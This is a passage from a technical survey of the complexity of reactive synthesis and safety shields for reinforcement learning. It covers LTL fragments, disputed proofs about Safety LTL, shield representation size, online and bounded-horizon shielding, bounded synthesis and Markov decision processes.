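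The quadratic bound for games also follows from another hypothesis that the new algorithms did not refute. Brunner and colleagues point out that these algorithms leave open whether formulas with clauses of any length need about 2^v steps, up to a polynomial factor in the number of clauses. The construction with the two halves works for clauses of any length. It turns a formula with c clauses into a game whose description has length L of about 2^(v/2) · c, so an algorithm that solves games in L^(2−ε) steps would test the formula in about 2^((1−ε/2)v) · c² steps. However, SETH had also looked safe for decades, so the failure to find a faster algorithm is weaker evidence than it was before October.

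Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. It says that testing whether a formula of length L is satisfiable takes more than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for every ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, and most other bounds based on ETH still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent.

None of this speeds up a solver. The hidden constant in the running time is so large that the algorithm is no use on any real input. If the constant were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent would drop below v at 65,536 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the algorithm tries all assignments one by one on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That threshold has more than 39,000 digits, so no formula that fits into a computer's memory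 comes near it. The improvements to 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, are almost as slight. The conjecture was that 3SUM takes about n² steps, but Williams solves it in O(n^1.9992), which saves about one percent for a million numbers, ignoring constants.

### What this changes for synthesis

None of these algorithms help with a shield for a safety requirement, because its game could already be solved in linear time. For goals beyond safety, the effect depends on how the designer describes the game.

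A circuit with v variables describes a graph of up to 2^v states, so an algorithm that is polynomial or quasipolynomial in the size of the graph takes exponential time in v, as the attractor algorithm does. The largest change is for simple stochastic games. The best earlier algorithms took roughly 2^√n steps on a graph with n states, which is doubly exponential in v. The October algorithms reduced this to a single exponential, and the polynomial algorithm of November only lowers the exponent further. No algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case, because all these games include safety games as a special case, and succinct safety games are EXPTIME-complete.

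In LTL synthesis, a Büchi automaton with N states leads to a parity game with up to N^O(N) positions and O(N) different numbers. The simple algorithms take 2^O(N² log N) steps to solve this game. The second bound of Calude and colleagues lowers this to 2^O(N log N), because 2^(d log d) is about N^O(N) when d is proportional to N. For N = 1,000, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from ten million to ten thousand. Since 2017, then, solving the game has taken about as long as writing down its graph, so a proof that parity games are in P would add little for LTL.

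The 2EXPTIME lower bound is unconditional, so the events of 2026 do not change it. The set-remembering formula showed that deterministic automata can need doubly exponentially many states. Given a polynomial algorithm for parity games, the lower bound implies that any translation from LTL to equivalent parity games that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game must also produce doubly exponential graphs for infinitely many formulas, however good the solver is. If the games were always much smaller, translating a formula and solving its game would decide realizability faster than the lower bound permits.

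## Which restricted specifications are cheaper?

The 2EXPTIME bound covers every LTL formula, but shield designers rarely need the whole language. A fragment of LTL leaves out some operators or restricts how they combine, and realizability is much easier to decide for some fragments. The difficulty depends mostly on how much information about the past a deterministic automaton has to store. If n bits are enough for a formula of length n, a circuit can hold them in its latches, which gives a succinct safety game that can be solved in exponential time. If the automaton may need 2^n bits, the game can have 2^(2^n) states.

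### Small automata and invariants

A designer can write the specification as a deterministic safety automaton instead of a formula, such as the five-state automaton for the water tank's valve rule. If the automaton lists a transition for every combination of inputs and outputs, it is already an explicit safety game, which the attractor algorithm solves in linear time.

Realizability is harder for several automata together because their numbers of states multiply, and no algorithm avoids this growth in general. Suppose the system must write out a whole Turing machine tape in every step. Each cell has its own automaton, which stores the previous contents of that cell and its two neighbours and checks the new content. These automata are all equally small, and together they enforce the same computation as the circuit in the EXPTIME-hardness proof. Realizability for a list of small automata is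 therefore EXPTIME-complete.

An invariant has the form Gα, where α refers only to the present values of the variables, as in "the two lights are never both green". Each step is independent of the last, so synthesis only requires checking whether every input has some output that makes α true. Questions of this form, "for all … there is …", make up the class Π₂ᵖ, which contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. But if α can relate the values at two consecutive steps, it can describe one step of a Turing machine, and the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete.

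### Looking back and looking a few steps ahead

Past operators mirror the future ones. Yψ ("yesterday") holds if ψ held in the previous step, and ψ S χ ("since") holds if χ held at some point and ψ has held ever since. With them, the valve rule becomes

G(open → ¬Y(close ∧ Y open) ∧ ¬YY(close ∧ Y open)).

A formula that puts "always" in front of a condition on the past needs only one bit of memory per subformula. For example, ψ S χ ("ψ since χ") holds now if χ holds now, or if ψ holds now and ψ S χ held a step ago. A circuit can update these bits at each step, so checking realizability takes at most exponential time, and Artale and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. They also recall that this form can express every safety requirement expressible in LTL, although the formula may be longer.

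A formula whose only temporal operator is "next" constrains only the first d + 1 steps, where d is how deeply the operators are nested. The game ends after that many rounds, and Arteche and Hermo show that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, as it is for circuit games with a limited number of rounds. Putting "always" in front of the formula applies the same condition starting at every step, so the game state must include the values from the last d steps. These take at most n · d bits for n variables, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

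### Finite plays and a withdrawn proof

LTL over finite traces has the same operators as LTL, but the system wins as soon as the play so far satisfies the formula. This suits tasks that end, such as delivering a set of packages. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi proved in 2015 that realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL over finite traces, as it is for LTL.

A year later, Baier, Camacho and colleagues (2016) argued in *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* that De Giacomo and Vardi were wrong. The new procedure stored only a set of subformulas that the rest of the play had to satisfy. In each round it tried every input, guessed an output and updated the set. An alternating machine can do this with polynomial memory, which would put the problem in EXPTIME.

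They withdrew the paper in November 2016 because of an error in the proof, probably in how it handles disjunction. For example, every play with two steps satisfies the formula Xp ∨ X¬p, where the environment controls p. But a procedure that stores a single set of subformulas has to choose p or ¬p for the next step before the environment moves, and the environment can then falsify that choice. To avoid choosing too early, a procedure must remember all the sets that are still possible, and there can be exponentially many.

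Synthesis from a finite-trace formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, and *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) extends this result to several formulas at once. The complexity class stays the same because a product of doubly exponential automata is still only doubly exponential in size.

Realizability is easier to check for safety requirements over finite traces. If a play satisfies such a requirement, so does its first step alone, so the system can satisfy the formula in one step and stop. Artale and colleagues conclude that the complexity of realizability drops to Π₂ᵖ. This result doesn't help with shields, because a shield has to keep running.

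### Is Safety LTL cheaper than full LTL?

Safety LTL is the most natural fragment for shields, but the complexity of its synthesis problem is disputed. Safety LTL formulas use "and", "or", "next", "always" and "release", but not "until" or "eventually", and they allow negation only directly in front of variables. ψ R χ ("ψ releases χ") means that χ must hold up to and including the first step where ψ holds, or forever if ψ never holds. Everyone agrees that the problem is in 2EXPTIME and EXPTIME-hard.

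Arteche and Hermo claimed in 2021 that it is EXPTIME-complete. They translated each formula into "always" over "next", and for every "or" they gave the system an extra variable to announce which half it would satisfy. The system has to set this variable at the start, so the translation turns the realizable formula Xp ∨ X¬p into an unrealizable one. The withdrawn paper apparently makes the same mistake.

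Artale and colleagues claimed the opposite in 2023, that Safety LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete. They started from LTL over finite traces, added a signal to mark the end of the trace, and swapped the players' roles. They describe the translated formula as linear in the length of the original, and a hardness proof needs its length to be at most polynomial. However, their rule for "release" copies one of its two subformulas four times, so ten nested releases can produce 4^10 copies, more than a million.

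In *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL* (2024), Arteche and Hermo said that both proofs, including their own, were incorrect, and left the question open. The March 2025 revision of Artale and colleagues' paper still reports that some of the fragments are 2EXPTIME-complete.

The conclusion may still be true even though the proof is wrong, and the flag-raising reduction for full LTL can be used to test it. In that reduction, the system writes out a computation of an alternating machine M cell by cell, and the environment raises a flag f one step after a cell it chooses to check. Three changes to this reduction remove every "until" and "eventually".

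1. Require that M's accepting state never appears, instead of requiring that it does. The environment now makes M's existential choices and the system makes the universal ones, so the system wins exactly if M does not accept.
2. State the rule for checking a cell as a prohibition: G¬(z₁ ∧ X(z₂ ∧ S ∧ N(wrong)) ∧ XXz₃). As before, S compares the addresses, and N(ψ) means that the flagged cell is in the next configuration and has property ψ. Every "until" is now inside a negation, and a negated "until" is a "release".
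3. Drop the assumption that the environment raises only one flag, because an assumption of this kind brings in an "eventually". Let N look for the first flag instead:

N(ψ) = (¬e ∧ ¬Xf) U (e ∧ ¬Xf ∧ X((¬e ∧ ¬Xf) U (ψ ∧ Xf))).

Here e marks the last cell of a configuration. Both searches stop at flagged cells, so all parts of the rule refer to the same cell even if the environment raises more flags later. A system that writes every cell correctly never breaks the rule, and the environment can still catch a wrong cell by flagging it one step later.

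The remaining rules, such as the one that makes the addresses count upwards, need only "next", "always" and "release". The whole formula is in Safety LTL and has polynomial length, so the problem is 2EXPTIME-hard. By this argument, Artale and colleagues reached the right answer, and restricting a specification to Safety LTL does not lower the worst-case complexity. Neither of the two disputed proofs uses this argument. Since two proofs on this question have already been wrong, the argument deserves a careful check, especially the new definition of N.

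### "Always" and "next" without "release"

Artale and colleagues also considered formulas that combine "always" and "next" freely, without "release". They placed this fragment in EXPTIME, on the grounds that a deterministic automaton of singly exponential size can recognise every violation. A variant of the set-remembering example contradicts this. With the same n-bit words and the same question q, consider

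G¬(¬q ∧ F(q ∧ ¬y) ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ), where Mᵢ = (wᵢ ∧ F(q ∧ wᵢ)) ∨ (¬wᵢ ∧ F(q ∧ ¬wᵢ)).

With only one question, the formula requires the output y to be on whenever the queried word came earlier. Moving the outer negation inwards turns every F into a G, so the formula belongs to the fragment. But a deterministic automaton needs 2^(2^n) states, because its states again have to record a set of words.

The same formula confirms a conjecture of Artale and colleagues that formulas about the future can be exponentially shorter than equivalent formulas that apply "always" to a formula about the past. A past formula of length k has an automaton with about 2^k states, so the past formula in any such equivalent must have length at least about 2^n.

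Realizability for "always" and "next" is also harder than they claimed, unless EXPTIME equals EXPSPACE. In the reduction, the system writes out a complete computation of an alternating exponential-time machine, with a row and column number for every cell, and then gives a closing signal. The environment names the cell to check only after this signal. Because the signal occurs only once, "eventually" is enough to locate that step, and the formula doesn't need "until". Alternating exponential-time machines solve exactly the problems in EXPSPACE, so the fragment is EXPSPACE-hard. Alur and colleagues had already noted in passing that a reduction of this kind needs only "eventually" and "next".

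### Deadlines and how to write them

*Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) describes an office door that must be locked at night and must eventually open if there is a fire. A controller can satisfy this specification by keeping the door locked until morning, even during a fire. To prevent this, the designer needs to set a deadline, which can be written with the formula F^[0,k] ψ, meaning that ψ holds within k steps.

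*Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2020) introduced extended bounded response LTL, which has three layers. The lowest layer contains Boolean operators, "next" and operators with deadlines. The middle layer adds "always", "and" and "release", where the releasing condition must come from the lowest layer. Only the top layer allows "or" between requirements without a deadline. For example, the language includes G(r → F^[0,k] g) but not G(p ∨ Gq). It also excludes the prohibition in the flag-raising reduction, because that prohibition joins several releases with "or" inside an "always".

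Cimatti and colleagues build the automaton by turning conditions with deadlines into conditions on the past, evaluated at the deadline. For example, G(r → F^[0,3] g) becomes the rule that if a request came three steps ago, at least one of the last four steps contained a grant. The parts without deadlines need only simple monitors. Realizability is EXPTIME-complete if a deadline of k steps is written out as k copies of "next".

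Writing time bounds in binary can add an exponential to the number of states a controller needs. For example, G(p ↔ F^[100,100] q) requires the output q to repeat the input p exactly 100 steps later. The number 100 has only seven binary digits, but the controller must remember the last 100 values of p, which takes 2^100 states, or about 10^30. A delay of 1,000 steps adds only three binary digits to each bound but raises the number of states to 2^1000, which has 302 decimal digits. In general, n digits can describe a delay of almost 2^n steps, which requires almost 2^(2^n) states.

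Arteche and Hermo note that binary bounds raise the complexity from EXPTIME to 2EXPTIME, and the lower bound is easier to prove than for full LTL. When the system writes out a tape with 2^m cells, each cell comes up again exactly 2^m steps later. A formula with binary bounds can refer to that step directly, so the environment needs no flag.

Many specifications with large deadlines still need few states, however. "Grant every request within 100 steps" needs only about a hundred, because the controller only has to track the oldest open request. Heim and Dimitrova reduce this further. Step-by-step expansion of F^[0,50] a gives 51 formulas, with deadlines from 50 down to 0, and they replace all of these with one formula with a timer.

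*A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (Hermo, Lucio and Sánchez, 2022) considers the rule that whenever an input e is on, an output s must be on now and for the next 2^100 steps. An automaton that counts down these steps needs more than 2^100 states. The tableau method splits the formula into cases, and after two steps the remaining requirements repeat, so the formula is realizable. The system can satisfy it by leaving s on forever.

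### GR(1): goals that recur

Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1), can express more than safety properties without requiring a large automaton. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Both may contain initial conditions, rules relating each step to the next, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. A typical requirement is "if every client releases the resource infinitely often, every client gets it infinitely often".

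The values of the variables and two counters are enough to track a GR(1) specification. One counter cycles through the recurring assumptions and the other through the recurring guarantees. A step gets priority 2 if it completes a round of guarantees, 1 if it only completes a round of assumptions, and 0 otherwise, which gives a parity game with only three priorities. Cimatti and colleagues put the solving time at O(N³) symbolic steps, where N is the size of the game graph. The graph can be exponentially large in the number of variables, and GR(1) realizability is EXPTIME-complete.

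### Formulas on a graph that is listed in full

Alur and colleagues instead take an explicit game graph and a formula as input, so their results show what the formula alone adds to the complexity. If the formula is a Boolean combination of conditions of the form "eventually p" and "infinitely often p", deciding the winner is PSPACE-complete. For "eventually p", it is enough to record which conditions have already come true, and this record changes at most once per condition. For "infinitely often p", they arrange the sets of conditions in a tree that a program can explore one branch at a time.

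Nesting "eventually" with "and" and "or" raises the complexity to EXPSPACE-complete. In the proof, the protagonist writes out a computation, and a formula must identify the symbol at position i without using "next" or "until". Alur and colleagues place each symbol between two addresses. The address in front counts up from 0, and the one behind counts down to 0 with its bits in reverse order. The formula requires the bits of the front address, then the symbol, then the bits of the rear address, with anything in between. The front bits cannot all appear in order before position i, and the rear bits cannot all appear in order after it, so only the symbol at position i fits.

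The following table collects the results. Unless it mentions a graph or an automaton, the input is a formula alone.

| Specification | Complexity of realizability |
|---|---|
| One deterministic safety automaton with all moves listed | linear time |
| "Always" over a condition on the present | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| "Next" only | PSPACE-complete |
| Explicit graph, Boolean combinations of "eventually p" and "infinitely often p" | PSPACE-complete |
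| Several small safety automata | EXPTIME-complete |
| "Always" over "next", or "always" over the past | EXPTIME-complete |
| Extended bounded response LTL, deadlines written out | EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | EXPTIME-complete |
| Explicit graph, Boolean combinations of formulas built from "eventually", "and" and "or" | EXPSPACE-complete |
| "Always" and "next", combined freely | EXPSPACE-hard, in 2EXPTIME |
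| Extended bounded response LTL, deadlines in binary | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Safety LTL | in 2EXPTIME, and 2EXPTIME-hard by the adapted flag-raising reduction |
| LTL over finite traces | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Explicit graph, "always" and "eventually" nested freely | 2EXPTIME-complete |

### What shields use

Most shield requirements fall at the low-complexity end of this table, usually as invariants or automata with a few states. In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the two valve positions and three stages since the last switch give only six combinations, and the water level multiplies these by about 100.

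If a designer writes the model as a premise, as in Ga → Gb, the formula is no longer a safety requirement, because the system could violate b now and still win if the environment violates a later. The game of Alshiekh and colleagues avoids this by keeping the model separate from the formula. The system wins only once the environment has left the model, and until then it must maintain b, which is a safety requirement.

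For larger systems, the size of the model limits synthesis more than the specification does. Suppose ten robots move on a grid of 100 squares and no two may share a square. This requirement is an invariant with 45 short clauses, one for each pair of robots, and needs no memory. The robots' positions have 100^10 = 10^20 combinations. An eleventh robot adds ten clauses and multiplies the number of combinations by 100.

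## Must the shield be large, and can it be computed one action at a time?

The exponential lower bound for circuit games applies to the time needed to find the winning region, not to the size of the finished shield. For the ten independent tanks, the winning region has 25^10 states, yet ten copies of one tank's shield protect the whole plant. A designer might accept a long computation if it produced a small circuit that answers quickly. If the result is too large to store, the designer might instead compute each answer at run time, only for the states the system visits.

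### Four ways to write down a shield

A shield has to check whether a state lies in the winning region. A lookup table for this check stores one answer per state. A decision tree tests one variable at a time, such as whether the valve is locked, until it reaches a leaf that stores the answer. A decision diagram is a decision tree that merges branches with the same continuation. A circuit computes the answer with logic gates and can reuse any intermediate result.

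In the small tank of capacity 8, the lost states are those where the valve is locked open at level 6 or 7 or locked closed at level 1. A decision tree for one tank needs four questions and has three leaves for winning states. A single tree for ten tanks has to test the second tank below each of these three leaves, the third below each of the resulting nine, and so on, so it has 3^10 = 59,049 winning leaves.

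Changing the order of the questions does not keep the tree small. A tank can be, for example, open and free at level 7, open and locked at level 1, or closed and locked at level 7. Any two of these states need different leaves, because a leaf that covers both also covers a lost state. Ten tanks can combine the three states in 3^10 ways, and each combination needs its own leaf. A decision diagram avoids this growth because all three winning branches of one tank lead to the same first question about the next.

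| Form of the shield | Size for ten tanks |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | 3 × 10^14 entries |
| Decision tree | at least 59,049 leaves |
| Decision diagram | 60 questions, each about one bit |
| Circuit | 69 gates, not counting inverters |

The size of a decision diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the input bits. To check that two n-bit numbers are equal, a diagram needs about 3n nodes if it tests the bits in pairs, but more than 2^n if it tests all the bits of one number first. For some functions, every order gives a large diagram. A circuit with about n² gates can multiply two n-bit numbers, but Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that any decision diagram for the middle bit of the product has exponential size. One can turn a table, tree or diagram into a circuit of roughly the same size, so a lower bound on circuit size applies to all four forms.

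*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares storing a shield as a table with storing it as a decision tree, for a car on a simulated highway. With three lanes and variable speed, the table has 232,216 entries and the tree has 555 nodes. The tree can test user-defined quantities, such as the distance to the nearest car. Using a tree reduces storage but not computation, because the program computes the full table first and then learns the tree from it.

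Rieder and colleagues note that permissive shields lead to large decision trees. Each leaf must give the exact set of allowed actions, whereas a controller that picks one action can treat two states alike if they share any safe action. They therefore split the explanation between a 57-node tree that groups the highway states by risk and smaller trees, averaging 45 nodes, that each show which actions the shield allows within one group.

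### Does every game have a small controller?

In *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, John Fearnley, Doron Peled and Sven Schewe measure a controller's size as the length of its program text plus the memory it uses. They write specifications in computation tree logic (CTL), which can require that something happens in at least one possible future or in all of them. Synthesis from CTL is EXPTIME-complete. The three prove that every realizable CTL formula has a controller of polynomial size if and only if PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

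If every realizable formula had such a controller, we could solve an EXPTIME-complete problem with polynomial memory by guessing the controller and checking it, as for LTL. Conversely, suppose PSPACE equals EXPTIME. Then a controller needs to store only the current state of the game. At each step, it goes through the possible outputs and tests whether the system can still win from the state that follows. The obvious test takes exponential time and memory, but by assumption some program can answer the same question with polynomial memory. Both halves of the argument also work for safety games described by circuits.

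Most theorists expect PSPACE and EXPTIME to differ, and if they do, no polynomial bounds the size of the controllers. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe also note the converse, that proving some formulas need large controllers would prove that PSPACE differs from EXPTIME, which seems very hard to do. They infer that the formulas engineers write may well have small controllers. That inference is weak, because formulas could often need large controllers even if this is hard to prove.

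A controller of polynomial size may still take exponential time to compute each output, which is too slow if the valve has to move within a second. The condition changes if the controller must also respond in polynomial time. Every realizable formula has such a controller if and only if EXPTIME is contained in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. The circuits must exist, but there need not be a practical way to find them. Equivalently, P/poly is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve using an "advice" string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input.

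If EXPTIME were contained in P/poly, it would also lie in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE that includes NP and Π₂ᵖ, so PSPACE would equal EXPTIME. Therefore, if PSPACE and EXPTIME differ, EXPTIME is not contained in P/poly.

### The price of not interfering

The theorem is about controllers that merely meet their specification. A maximally permissive shield must also allow every action that is safe, and an adaptation of the same proof shows how much this can add. Let L be any problem in EXPTIME, and let M be an alternating machine that solves it with polynomial memory. For each input length n, build one game:

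1. The environment chooses an input x of n bits, and the circuit writes it on M's tape.
2. The system chooses "play" or "stop". After "stop" nothing changes any more, and the system is safe forever.
3. After "play" the circuit simulates M as in the EXPTIME-hardness proof. The environment makes the existential choices, the system makes the universal ones, and BAD turns on if M accepts.

The circuit has polynomial size, although this one game covers all 2^n inputs. After "play", the system can stay safe exactly when M rejects x, so a maximally permissive shield allows "play" for exactly these inputs. If such shields always had polynomial-size circuits, we could build a polynomial-size circuit for L by feeding x into the shield for length n and negating its output for "play". Since L can be any problem in EXPTIME, EXPTIME would be contained in P/poly.

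The converse also holds. Deciding whether a given state of a given game is winning is in EXPTIME. If EXPTIME is contained in P/poly, polynomial-size circuits can decide this, and fixing the inputs that describe the game turns such a circuit into a small shield for that game. Maximally permissive shields therefore always have polynomial-size circuits if and only if EXPTIME is contained in P/poly.

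In these games, safety alone does not require a large shield, because a shield that always stops is correct and has constant size. An intermediate shield can allow "play" only for inputs that it quickly recognises as harmless, and the more of them it recognises, the closer it comes to solving L. However, where the system has no safe way to stop, even a very restrictive shield has to contain a winning controller, and such controllers cannot all be small unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

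Even if every game had a polynomial-size shield circuit, no program could find such a circuit for every game in polynomial time. If a program could, evaluating the circuits it found would solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

The distinction between finding a solution and writing it down also matters for Markov decision processes, where actions have random outcomes and the aim is to collect reward. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, proves that if PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, some compactly described processes have no polynomial-size circuit for any policy whose reward is within a polynomial factor of the best. Good policies were already known to be hard to compute, but that did not rule out short descriptions, since a three-colouring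 of a graph is short to write down even when it is hard to find. Accepting a reward within a polynomial factor of the best therefore does not guarantee a small policy, whereas settling for less in the games with "stop" shrinks the shield to constant size.

Zhu, Huang and Russell's *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes processes whose rules fit into small circuits with a fixed number of layers, while the function that gives the best achievable reward for each action needs exponentially large circuits of the same kind. At polynomial size, such circuits cannot even compute whether the number of 1s in their input is even, so the result does not rule out small shields with more layers.

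### Judging one action at run time

An online shield checks actions while the system is running. In the worst case, checking a single action is as hard as solving the whole game. Suppose we take any succinct safety game and add a first round in which the system chooses "play" or "stop". Then "play" is safe forever exactly when the system can win the original game, so deciding whether a single action is safe is EXPTIME-complete.

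Long precomputation does not avoid this limit. If it could always produce a polynomial amount of data that let a run-time program answer every question about the game in polynomial time, that data could serve as advice, and EXPTIME would again be contained in P/poly.

Online shielding can, however, avoid analyzing states that never come up. If only a thousand states are reachable from the current one, the attractor algorithm can run on just those, no matter how many states the variables could describe. The shield can also work with a model that changes during operation.

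Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on a two-player version of the game Snake. A snake can turn only at crossings, so the shield has the time the snake spends in a corridor to analyse the next crossing. It assigns probabilities to the opponent's moves and computes the risk of a collision within the next h steps. In 200 measured computations per setting, the results were as follows:

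| Horizon h | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| close to 30 | over 10 seconds | minutes |

Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon but hardly at all with the snake's length, even though the number of possible positions grows exponentially with that length. With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. An earlier offline shield for a similar game took about six hours to compute with a horizon of only 10.

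The method's computation time has no guaranteed maximum, so the snake may reach the crossing before the answer is ready. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the agent can wait. It would also fail if every state required a decision, because there would be no spare time and far more branches to examine.

### How a short look-ahead goes wrong

A k-step check allows an action if the system can then avoid unsafe states for k steps, counting the action itself as the first. If k is polynomial in the size of the circuit, this limit on the number of rounds makes the problem PSPACE-complete instead of EXPTIME-complete. The running time still grows exponentially with k.

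The guarantee also becomes weaker. For example, a robot at a junction can either wait or enter a one-way corridor of k cells with a pit after the last one. A robot that enters is in cell 1 after one step and in the pit after k + 1, so the k-step check finds no unsafe state and lets it enter. Once the robot is in cell 1, the pit is k steps away, and the check rejects the only move left, one step too late to keep the robot out of the corridor.

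A counter with n bits can describe a corridor of 2^n cells, so no horizon polynomial in n is enough for every game, though a horizon as long as the number of states is always enough.

Atari games contain both short-term and long-term dangers. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for these games and shielded trained agents by running the emulator ahead. The emulator is deterministic, so there is no adversary, and the shield only has to find one safe path. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 18^5 = 1,889,568 five-step paths. The shield usually examines far fewer, because it tries the agent's plan first and looks for alternatives only if that plan is unsafe.

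With a horizon of five, both shielded agents satisfied every property whose violations result from the last ten frames, such as not overheating a gun. However, one agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield. In Bowling, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. Checking every path of 200 frames would mean examining at least 10^251 paths.

A shield can look only k steps ahead and keep the full guarantee, but it needs a set of states in which the system is known to be able to stay safe forever, such as those where a robot is parked. The shield allows an action only if a fixed backup plan would then bring the system into this set within k steps, whatever the environment does. If the next action fails this test, the system follows the backup plan that the previous test approved. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues describe a method of this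 type, called model predictive shielding.

Since the backup plan is fixed, only the environment has choices, and deciding whether the plan can fail within polynomially many steps is in NP. But fixing the plan makes the shield less permissive, because it blocks a safe action if the robot would need k + 1 steps to park, or if some other plan would work but the backup plan would not.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the horizon differently, by adding a learned estimate of later danger at the end of each simulated path. The estimate can catch hazards beyond the simulated steps, but it may be wrong, so it proves nothing about them.

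### Searching for a small controller first

Bounded synthesis starts from the controller instead of the game. It checks whether any controller with one state meets the specification, then tries two states, three, and so on. The lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis* call such algorithms "output-sensitive", meaning that their complexity depends on the size of the controller as well as the length of the formula.

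To check a candidate with N states, one translates the negated formula into a nondeterministic automaton with m states, where m is at most exponential in the formula's length. Running the candidate and the automaton side by side gives a graph with N · m nodes. The candidate is correct if no path from the start visits marked nodes infinitely often. A numbering of the reachable nodes proves this if the number never falls along an edge and rises along every edge that enters a marked node. A loop through a marked node would then end at a higher number than it started with, which is impossible.

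A solver can search for the controller and the numbering at the same time. An ordinary Boolean formula for this problem has separate variables for every controller state and every combination of inputs, so its size grows with 2^i for i input variables. *Encodings of Bounded Synthesis* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by using quantified Boolean formulas, which can express "for all inputs" directly.

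On a simple arbiter, which shares a resource among several clients, the quantified version solved all sizes up to eight clients in a total of 2.7 seconds, while the ordinary version took 1,009 seconds to reach seven. An even more compact version, which also avoids listing the controller's states, only reached three clients because the solvers for its richer logic were weaker. On a benchmark called the generalized buffer, both the ordinary and the quantified version stopped at size 2, while the game-based tool Acacia reached size 6. But where both Acacia and the quantified version succeeded, bounded synthesis produced much smaller circuits. Acacia's strategies may depend on the state of the specification's automaton, which often records more information than the controller needs.

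One can limit other features of the controller in the same way. Finkbeiner and Klein also limited the number of cycles for the AMBA bus component whose controller shrank from 14 states to 7. The 14-state controller has 61 cycles and the one from bounded synthesis has 19, but there is a 7-state controller with only 7 cycles.

Asking for a small controller can make an easy problem hard. If the specification is a deterministic Büchi automaton, deciding whether any controller exists takes quadratic time. Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues prove in *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments* that deciding whether a controller with at most N states exists is NP-complete, if N is written in unary, as N symbols. If the environment's number of states is also bounded, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of questions of the form "there is … for all …". The researchers conclude that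 one cannot expect to do better than brute-force search, but NP-completeness does not rule out a search that skips most candidates, as satisfiability solvers often do.

LTL synthesis and circuit games can be easier to solve when a small controller exists. A program can try every circuit with at most s gates and latches, one at a time, and check each against the specification, using memory polynomial in s and in the length of the specification. Polynomial memory is therefore enough to find a controller of polynomial size if one exists, even for LTL, where synthesis in general takes doubly exponential time. If none exists, the search continues to larger circuits until it finds a controller or a parallel search finds a winning strategy for the environment.

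The smallest controller is often a poor shield because it can block safe actions. In the game with "play" and "stop", bounded synthesis finds a single-state controller that always stops. The designer can require the shield to allow every safe action, but the controller must then recognise the winning region, so it cannot be small for every game unless EXPTIME is contained in P/poly.

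## What do chance, hidden state, several agents and continuous variables add?

In a safety game, one system sees the whole state, the environment may do anything the model permits, and the number of states is finite. Real shields often have to work without one of these conditions. A delivery drone may have to accept a small risk, because no flight plan is safe in every gust of wind. Its sensors show only part of the state, other drones share the airspace, and its position is a real number. Adding chance alone hardly changes the complexity of synthesis, while having two agents with private information makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

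### Chance

In a Markov decision process (MDP), dice replace the environment. For every state s and action a, the model gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each state s′. Let β(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s that any strategy can achieve. Then β is 1 at unsafe states, and everywhere else

β(s) = min over all actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. If several functions satisfy these equations, β is the smallest. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that linear programming computes β in polynomial time, but that practical tools prefer value iteration. This method starts with 0 at every safe state and applies the equation again and again.

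Value iteration approaches β from below, so a shield that stops iterating early underestimates the risk. Suppose that in each step a machine crashes with probability 0.01, shuts down safely with probability 0.01 and otherwise keeps running. Its probability of eventually crashing is 50%, but after ten rounds value iteration has only reached 9%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that also compute an upper bound.

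### What a risk threshold allows

If the designer accepts no risk, the shield depends only on which outcomes have positive probability, not on their exact probabilities. It is the same shield as for the safety game in which the environment can choose any of those outcomes.

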